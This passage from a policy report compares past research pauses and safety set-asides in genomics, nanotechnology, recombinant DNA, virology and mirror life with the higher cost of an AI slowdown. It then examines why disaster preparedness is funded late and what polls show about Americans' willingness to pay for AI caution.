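The share also applies to only one budget, so companies and other agencies working on the same technology contribute nothing. Researchers may have no power to act on what they learn. The programme's advisers wrote in 2005 that a government grant programme could not, by law, effectively present policy recommendations to the country.

Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in its sample week, so a 5 percent minimum would have changed nothing there. The one-third share that Bengio and his co-authors want for AI is more than six times the share that the genome project reserved.

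### Counting nanotechnology safety

Nanotechnology uses materials between about 1 and 100 nanometres across, at most a thousandth of the thickness of a sheet of paper. A substance can become more chemically reactive at that scale, so tiny particles of a familiar material might harm the lungs of people who breathe them in. The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates the US government's nanotechnology research, and the 2003 law that authorizes it sets no minimum share of funding for safety research.

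For 2006, agencies reported spending $37.7 million on environmental, health and safety research, about 3 percent of the initiative's $1.3 billion. The archived page National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget* gives later totals of nearly $650 million for such research since 2005 and almost $18 billion for the whole initiative since 2001, both including requested money. About $3 billion of the larger sum dates from before 2005. Safety's average share from 2005 was therefore

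$0.65 billion ÷ $15 billion ≈ 4.3 percent

Since the 2006 share was only 3 percent, later years must have been higher.

These figures depend on agencies' own labels. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, checked the 119 projects that agencies had listed as safety research for 2006. It found that 22 of them, which received about a fifth of the money, were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many of these aimed to use nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect other hazards. Without the 22 projects, the safety share for 2006 falls from 2.9 to 2.3 percent.

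Later that year, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, similarly found that the official count included work that did not directly address risk. It also found that the government's research strategy lacked clear goals and a way to hold agencies accountable for meeting them. A second committee warned in 2012 that the initiative's two jobs, promoting nanotechnology and investigating its dangers, could conflict.

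The category was called "Environment, Health, and Safety" in the 2018 budget, according to JD Supra's *NNI Publishes Supplement to President’s 2018 Budget Request*, but the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026) calls it "Responsible Development". The new heading is broad enough to include ethical and social questions, so the old and new shares are hard to compare. The total request fell from $1.8 billion for 2013 to $1.45 billion for 2026, before adjusting for inflation. All six main recommendations in the National Academies' 2025 review concern laboratories, equipment and the people who use them.

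### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes for cancer or drug resistance might escape from a laboratory. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, proposed in April 1974 a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, an NIH advisory committee to draft safety rules, and an international meeting.

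The committee's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first voluntary one in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it. Other recombinant DNA work continued.

The meeting took place seven months later at Asilomar, in California. About 150 scientists from several countries spent four days there with a group of lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict guidelines, with stronger precautions for more dangerous experiments.

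The rules lasted much longer than the moratorium. NIH issued its own guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them in 1978, as experiments continued without the harms people had feared. By the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments. The guidelines have remained in use, with revisions, for nearly 50 years, and in August NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research".

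Watson signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it because he thought the fears were exaggerated. Later evidence mostly supports him, but nobody had that evidence in 1974. Scientists also gave up only seven months in return for rules that let them continue with public consent.

It helped that the moratorium came early. Grace points out in her case study of Asilomar that the technology was only a few years old and moving fast. There was already some commercial interest, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety and business hopes. But Genentech, which turned the technique into medicines, was not founded until 1976, and the first such drug, human insulin, reached patients in 1982. The moratorium delayed some scientists' discoveries but took no product off the market.

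### Pausing and banning risky virology

In January 2012, after two teams had made a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals, flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year.

The next pause came from the government. In the summer of 2014, accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax, alarmed the public. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. Researchers often call this gain-of-function work. The White House also asked scientists already funded to do such experiments to stop voluntarily.

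The pause lasted 38 months, until December 2017. Collins, by then the director of NIH, said it had halted 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted. Some of the exempted work was useful for developing vaccines and drugs, so the pause most affected the experiments with the least immediate benefit. For some researchers it continued in practice after it formally ended, and two bird flu projects were not approved until 2018, about four years after the pause began.

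NIH used the time to commission a roughly 1,000-page study of the risks and benefits, and the government set up a special review for future proposals. These efforts moved some resources into safety. In *More tedium to call out*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised the experiments, dismisses what researchers have published on the subject as "wishy-washy words" and argues that the research never delivered its main promised benefit, predicting the next pandemic virus.

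President Trump went further in May 2025, when he ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and write a stricter policy. NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July 2026, bans federal funding for seven categories of work on pathogens that could seriously harm society, including making a disease spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. An independent panel must review borderline projects, normally within 90 days. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy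 the first explicit ban on such research.

The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies issue guidance and set up the reviews, and the policy gives them up to 180 days to do so. If they take the full 180 days, projects that stopped when NIH carried out the order in June 2025 will have been idle for about 19 months.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban and the decision to make scientists responsible for recognising dangerous work. Huxiu quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who also supports tighter control, as warning that nobody can be sure how the policy will work in practice and that it could be too strict or too lax. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The tuberculosis suspensions partly support her view, because the disease spreads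 slowly and is treatable, so an accident would be much less likely to start a pandemic than one involving a new flu virus.

The new policy also burdens research far beyond the banned experiments. Every scientist seeking federal money for life sciences must state in writing whether the proposal might qualify as dangerous, and institutions must train their researchers every year. If officials interpret the seven categories broadly, the paperwork and the cancellation of useful projects could do more harm than the loss of the experiments that most worried the critics.

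### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating one, because immune systems might fail to recognise it and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it.

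The scientists who warned against creating mirror organisms published a 299-page technical report with their warning. Several of them had regarded such organisms as a long-term research goal but changed their minds after their own analysis, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They asked funders not to support work on mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that it was safe, UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі* reports. Under their proposal, research on individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs, would continue.

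By 2026 the call had gained official support. The July policy counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and therefore bars federal money for such work. Scientists discussed the danger at meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argues that prevention is the only reliable defence, because the knowledge could spread quickly once one laboratory had succeeded. RAND wants the United States to work with China and other rivals, since a ban among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

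Some scientists still think a ban is premature. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that nobody has observed a complete mirror organism, and that British government advisers have noted that its reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* reports that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. Two microbiologists, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, concluded in June 2026 that making mirror organisms failed the test they use for risky experiments, because even a remote chance of an existential accident was too high. Wain-Hobson agrees, but complains that the two have defended gain-of-function research.

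The scientists who gave up this goal made a small sacrifice, because they estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Keeping to that decision will be harder if research on mirror molecules makes a complete organism much easier to build.

### Why a halt in AI would cost more

The four tests from the start of the report give these results:

| Case | What did the payer give up? | Would it have happened anyway? | How large was it? | Did it survive a higher cost? |
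|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome set-aside | Money for sequencing | Not at first; required by law from 1993 | 3 to 5 percent of the budget | The money did; the working group did not |
| Nanotechnology safety research | Money for other nanotechnology | Partly, since some agencies already had to study hazards | About 4 percent, probably overstated | No legal minimum protects it |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Seven months of certain experiments | Probably not so early | Large for a few laboratories, small for biology | It ended before the technique had products to sell |
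| Virology pause, 2014–17 | Up to 38 months of 11 projects, less of ten others | The government imposed it after accidents | A tiny part of NIH's research | Partly; NIH exempted nearly half the projects |
| Virology suspension since 2025 | 40 projects | The president ordered it | Well under 1 percent of NIH's grants | It led to a wider ban |
| Mirror bacteria | A long-term research goal | No; several authors had wanted to pursue it | Very little so far | Not yet tested |

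Every case passes the first test, but nobody gave up a large part of what they had. In the virology cases, the government made the decision and a few dozen research teams bore most of the burden.

A halt in AI would cost far more. On the generous assumptions used earlier for Anthropic's six-week delay, a delay as long as the recombinant DNA moratorium would cost that one company up to

$5.2 billion × 30/13 ≈ $12 billion per quarter

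for as long as it remained behind schedule. The biologists of 1974 had no comparable income to lose.

A moratorium on AI research would also be harder to enforce. Academic biologists depend on public grants and build their careers by publishing, so a scientist who ignored the biology moratorium would have had to hide the results or admit to breaking it. AI companies raise their own money and can profit from a training method without disclosing it. Even in virology, the 2026 policy does not ban privately funded research, and the government says it would need a new law to do so.

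The biologists also had less to fear from rivals than AI companies do. So few laboratories could do the experiments that their leading scientists could meet in one place. A team that waited risked losing credit for a discovery, while an AI company that stopped alone for seven months would probably lose its lead.

Finally, biologists could stop a few experiments and continue the rest of their work. For example, they can develop mirror drugs without making a mirror bacterium. It is harder for AI companies to stop only the dangerous work, because the same training that makes a model better at writing software can make it better at breaking into computers. During a pause, they could keep selling finished models, but they would give up the more capable ones that their customers and investors are waiting for.

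## Why defences against rare disasters are funded late and then cut

Vaccine factories, asteroid searches and guards on nuclear stores need money every year for a disaster that may not happen for decades, though they don't require anyone to halt research or give up a product. The sums are often small by government standards, yet the United States has tended to pay them only after a scare and to lose interest soon afterwards.

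Economists call protection against rare disasters a public good because it covers everybody, including people who refuse to pay. A company that deflected an asteroid would protect customers and non-customers alike, so it would struggle to charge for the service. Governments therefore have to pay, and the politicians in charge have little to show for the money.

Suppose a defence costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a $200 billion loss from a disaster that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Its expected benefit is $2 billion a year, twice the cost. But the chance that no such disaster happens during a four-year presidential term is

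0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96

In 24 terms out of 25, then, voters see $4 billion spent and no disaster. If a disaster begins and the defence works, they may notice only a small outbreak or a minor flood, and they can't see how bad it would otherwise have been. Each year without a disaster also makes the programme easier to cut.

### How voters treat disaster spending

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters. They combined county results from the presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with records of storm, flood and earthquake damage and of federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and emergency planning. They allowed for national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so a county that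 always floods or always votes Republican would not distort the result.

When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. Only relief paid directly to individuals helped the party, and money for shared work such as clearing debris gained it nothing. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1. In France, too, voters did not reward mayors who drew up plans to prevent natural disasters.

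The neglect was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so each dollar saved

0.00105 × $47 billion ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

in four years. A levee lasts longer than that. With 4 percent interest and 6 percent wear a year, they put the total saving at about $15 for each dollar spent.

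Statistical error alone means the $15 figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average for projects that the government chose to build, and the next project on the list would probably save less. Still, $3 back for each dollar would be a good investment.

The study's own tests don't support the idea that voters are simply impatient, though the word "myopic" suggests it. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. Relief paid in the year before an election also had about the same effect as relief over the previous three years.

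Election results don't show whether voters dislike preparedness or never hear about it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, therefore asked people directly. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent wanted to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent wanted relief first. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. In a second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, most people again put prevention first.

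Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. In general elections between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 75 percent of all the measures that state legislatures put to them, and 82 percent of those for disaster prevention. Only 11 measures were for disaster prevention, so one more defeat would have lowered that share to 73 percent. Prevention therefore seems about as popular as other causes on the ballot.

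Other surveys have found similar results. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. People who had lived through a disaster did not favour preparedness more than others did, but patient people did. Support for a flood-control dam fell when the researchers quoted a higher price.

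Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, but state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. An official who believes this has little reason to publicise a new flood barrier, so voters who like prevention may not learn who provided it.

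In the late 1990s, an American programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. The Democrats, who held the presidency, gained 1.9 points more in these places than elsewhere between the 1996 and 2000 elections, although Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake shook the Seattle area. It later received credit for limiting the damage there.

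A disaster can make people temporarily willing to pay for protection. Experts had warned for years about California's levees, but voters did not approve $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control until 2006, after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents ranked repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large drop.

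### Pandemic defence after Covid-19

In September 2021, while Covid-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the White House (2021) published a plan to spend $65.3 billion on pandemic defence over seven to ten years, in addition to existing budgets. Vaccines would get $24.2 billion, treatments $11.8 billion, and early-warning systems $3.1 billion. The main goal was to design, test and review a vaccine within 100 days of spotting a new threat and to make enough for the whole country within 130. The plan would have cost about 0.3 percent of one year's GDP, while the pandemic had cost the country nearly 4 percent.

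President Biden had first proposed $30 billion over four years. NY1 (2021) reported that his administration then asked for $15 billion to $20 billion as a first instalment. A House committee included $16 billion in its bill, but senators were discussing no more than $8 billion, according to an opinion article in The Hill. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the law that emerged from those talks, contained nothing for the plan.

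The White House (2022) then asked for $88.2 billion over five years, and Congress did not provide it. The next year it asked for $20 billion over five years, which Congress had still not funded by January 2024, according to Healio (2024). In March 2024 a spending package added $15 million to the national stockpile of emergency medicines but took back $4.3 billion in Covid-19 money that Republicans called unnecessary, Axios (2024) reported.

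Congress had meanwhile approved about $4.6 trillion in pandemic relief, roughly 70 times the cost of the plan. Much of it went directly to households and businesses, and Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward presidents for this kind of spending.

Ordinary preparedness budgets did grow. ASPR (2026), the federal agency for medical emergencies, lists $3.2 billion in 2026 for developing and stockpiling vaccines, drugs and equipment. The same budgets came to about $2.4 billion in 2021, and inflation accounts for more than half of the increase. The plan called for an extra $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year, so the agency's entire $3.2 billion is less than half of the proposed increase. The comparison is incomplete because other agencies also spend money on pandemic defence.

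In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services redirected money from Project NextGen, a programme for better Covid-19 vaccines and treatments that had promised four vaccine makers $551 million for clinical trials. A spokeswoman told CBS News that the programme was wasteful and had neglected "broader pandemic preparedness". That month the department also cancelled Moderna's funding for a bird flu vaccine, and in August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

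An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a harmless part of a virus, and manufacturers can rewrite them quickly when a new virus appears. The department argued that these vaccines protect poorly against infections of the nose and throat. Its complaint about relying too heavily on Covid-19 research was reasonable, but it applies much less to mRNA vaccines, which the 2021 plan valued because the same method could work against many viruses. If manufacturers need longer to produce the first doses, more people will die before a vaccine reaches them.

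Congress has resisted some of the cuts. Its February 2026 spending law gave the National Institutes of Health $48.7 billion, although the administration had asked for $27.9 billion, according to BioCentury's *Spending law a rebuke to proposed White House biomedical cuts* (2026). The law also raised the budget of BARDA, which pays companies to develop emergency vaccines and drugs, to $1.05 billion. But for 2027 the president asked for only $654 million for BARDA, a cut of 38 percent. According to ASPR, the federal preparedness agency, he also wants to end its hospital preparedness programme and its funding for a reserve of more than 260,000 medical volunteers.

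CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that the government's own specialists put BARDA's needs at $33.2 billion over three years. This is about $11 billion a year, or 17 times the president's request. Agencies have an interest in high estimates, but only an enormous exaggeration could explain a gap that large.

### Finding and deflecting asteroids

Asteroid defence also began with a scare, when fragments of a comet struck Jupiter in July 1994 and left dark marks larger than the Earth, which amateur astronomers could see through small telescopes. Congress pressed NASA for a search, and in 1998 the agency accepted a ten-year goal of finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre wide, which is large enough to ruin harvests around the world. NASA reached the goal by 2011, slightly late, after spending only about $4 million a year for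 most of that time. No known asteroid of this size has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next century.

Smaller asteroids are far more numerous and harder to see. Astronomers estimate that about 25,000 are at least 140 metres wide, and any one of these could destroy a large city. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of them by the end of 2020. Congress did not provide enough money, and by the deadline NASA had found only about 40 percent.

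Funding rose after another scare. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and about 1,500 people sought treatment for injuries, mostly from broken glass. NASA's budget for finding asteroids doubled the next year to $40 million. The meteor was only about 20 metres across, far smaller than the asteroids covered by the 2005 target, but millions of people had watched videos of it.

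NASA has since shown that it can move an asteroid. Its DART mission, which cost about $325 million, crashed a spacecraft into the harmless asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit around a larger asteroid by 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds set as the minimum for success. Deflection works best years before an impact, so its value depends on finding the asteroid in time.

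NEO Surveyor, the space telescope that should finish the search, will look for dark asteroids by their heat. In 2022, months before DART's success, NASA proposed giving it $40 million for the following year instead of the planned $170 million or so, because other missions needed money. This delayed the launch by about two years. NASA later committed to launching it by June 2028 at a total cost of $1.2 billion, about twice the early estimates. The delay caused part of the increase. If all goes well, astronomers expect the telescope to reach the 90 percent goal, originally due in 2020, in the late 2030s, about a decade after launch.

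### Dismantling Soviet weapons

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons in countries that could barely pay the soldiers guarding them. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, proposed that the United States pay to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. A plan to take $1 billion from the defence budget for Soviet aid had just failed because members of Congress feared that voters would resent foreign aid during a weak economy. Nunn and Lugar's smaller version let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget. The Senate approved it by 86 votes to 8.

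The programme cost the Pentagon roughly $400 million a year over the next two decades, or about $8 billion in all. That took money from other military uses, but only around a tenth of one percent of American defence spending. The Energy Department spent billions more on protecting nuclear materials.

By the time the original agreement with Russia ended in 2013, the programme had helped to deactivate about 7,600 warheads and destroy around 900 long-range missiles, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by 1996. In 1994 an American team also flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for more than 20 bombs, out of a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan. Treaties and the new governments' own decisions also contributed to these results.

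Some members of Congress objected that American aid let Russia spend its own money on new weapons. A country can dismantle weapons abroad only with the consent of the government that owns them, and Russian officials disliked giving American inspectors access to secret sites. As Russia became richer, it needed the money less, and in 2012 it announced that it would not renew the agreement on its existing terms. A narrower deal followed in 2013, but relations collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea the next year. Congress restricted further spending in Russia, and in December 2014 Russia told American officials that it would end most of the remaining work on securing nuclear material.

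### What made the successes possible

The search for large asteroids and the Nunn-Lugar programme had results that officials could count. NASA could report what share of the asteroids it had found, and senators could visit a missile silo and watch workers blow it up. It is much harder to show that a programme prevented a pandemic. Countable results also made failure visible, but this was not enough to secure the 140-metre asteroid target, which Congress set without providing the money to meet it.

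Both programmes cost little compared with the budgets that funded them, and neither required a new tax. They also had some near-term benefits. Astronomers gained discoveries from the asteroid search, American companies won contracts to dismantle Soviet weapons, and the Pentagon could expect to face fewer missiles. The 2021 pandemic plan would also have helped drug companies and laboratories, but its first instalment needed billions of dollars of new spending in a bill that divided the parties.

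The programme also benefited from committed supporters such as Lugar, who stayed in the Senate until 2013 and regularly published counts of the weapons destroyed, which supporters could cite when defending its budget. Vaccine and drug capacity needs the same protection from cuts, because a factory without regular orders loses its staff and a stockpile eventually expires. The White House plan proposed having emergency vaccine factories make ordinary products between pandemics, so that they would be useful even if no disaster occurred.

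### What Americans say about AI

Most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly when the question mentions no downside to slowing it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right, and 8 percent too slowly. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

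About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But most said the same of economic growth, and about half said it of technological innovation. Respondents could rate all these goals as important without choosing between them.

People who say AI is advancing "too fast" do not necessarily think it endangers humanity. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) found that 57 percent of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. Asked for their main reason, 27 percent of this group said AI would erode human abilities and relationships, and 17 percent worried about people's ability to control it. Loss of control was therefore the main concern of only about one adult in ten. Some people who favour slower AI may want to protect jobs or schools and have little interest in paying for research on catastrophe.

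Some polls do mention a trade-off. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports an Axios Harris poll in which people could accept slower progress to get AI right. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes the source of the 75 percent that Fox cites, a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution.

| Poll | Cost of caution in the question | Chose caution | Chose speed |
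|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 2026 | None | 64% said "too fast" | 8% said "too slow" |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Slower progress | 77% | 23% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Perhaps not being the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of each party | Not reported |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Passing up a decisive advantage over China | 50% | 23% |

Caution got more support in two of the questions that mentioned a drawback to it than in the one that didn't. This is weak evidence that people would accept the drawback, because the wording also made speed unattractive. The Axios Harris poll paired rapid progress with "risking mistakes", and the AI Policy Institute described caution as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists. When the institute's other question offered a decisive advantage over Beijing, support for caution fell to 50 percent, but speed still wasn't popular, and about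 a quarter of respondents chose neither.

The people answering these questions were not asked to pay anything themselves. When pollsters name a sum, support can depend on its size. In 2018, AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute asked Americans whether they would support a monthly fee on their electricity bill to combat climate change. At $1, 57 percent said they would, but at $40 only 23 percent did.

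Climate change divides the parties more than AI does, so these percentages may not carry over. A better AI poll could still ask about sums like these. Shulman and Thornley's package against catastrophes would cost about $10 a month per American, while 1 percent of GDP would cost about $71. A respondent who wants AI to slow down might readily accept the first and refuse the second.

### Why people promise more than they pay

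Even when a survey question names a price, people may not pay what they say they would. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues compared the results of 28 studies in which some people said what they would pay for something and others actually paid. The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, and the average was 2.6 because a few studies found very large gaps. Most of these studies concerned small sums, so nobody knows how large the gap would be for a tax to reduce the risk from AI.

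Respondents don't have to pay what they offer, and many want to seem responsible to themselves or the interviewer. They also usually consider one cause at a time, so a household might offer $200 a year each for AI safety, pandemic defence and asteroid searches, then find that it can't spare $600.

People also struggle to match what they would pay to the size of a benefit. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and co-authors asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Someone who offers $100 to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point might therefore offer nearly as much for a tenth of that reduction.

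Many people who support slower AI probably expect technology companies to bear the cost, but customers would also wait longer for better products, and workers might own shares in the companies through their pension funds. Because safety research is a public good, taxpayers also have a reason to support it in polls but oppose the tax that would fund it.

Ballots are a better test because voters know that the result may cost them money. Gilens and colleagues found one disaster measure that had a statewide poll shortly before the vote: California's 2006 flood-control bonds. In the poll, 59.6 percent of those with an opinion supported the bonds, and 64.3 percent of voters approved them. But bonds spread the cost over many years of general state budgets. In Washington state in 2018, a poll a month before the election found 50 percent support for a fee on carbon emissions, which would have raised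 fuel prices. After oil companies spent around $30 million opposing the fee, only 43 percent voted for it.

Voters rarely get to vote on AI separately, so someone willing to pay for caution may have to choose a candidate he disagrees with on health care or immigration. He also may not know which candidate would handle AI better. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally.
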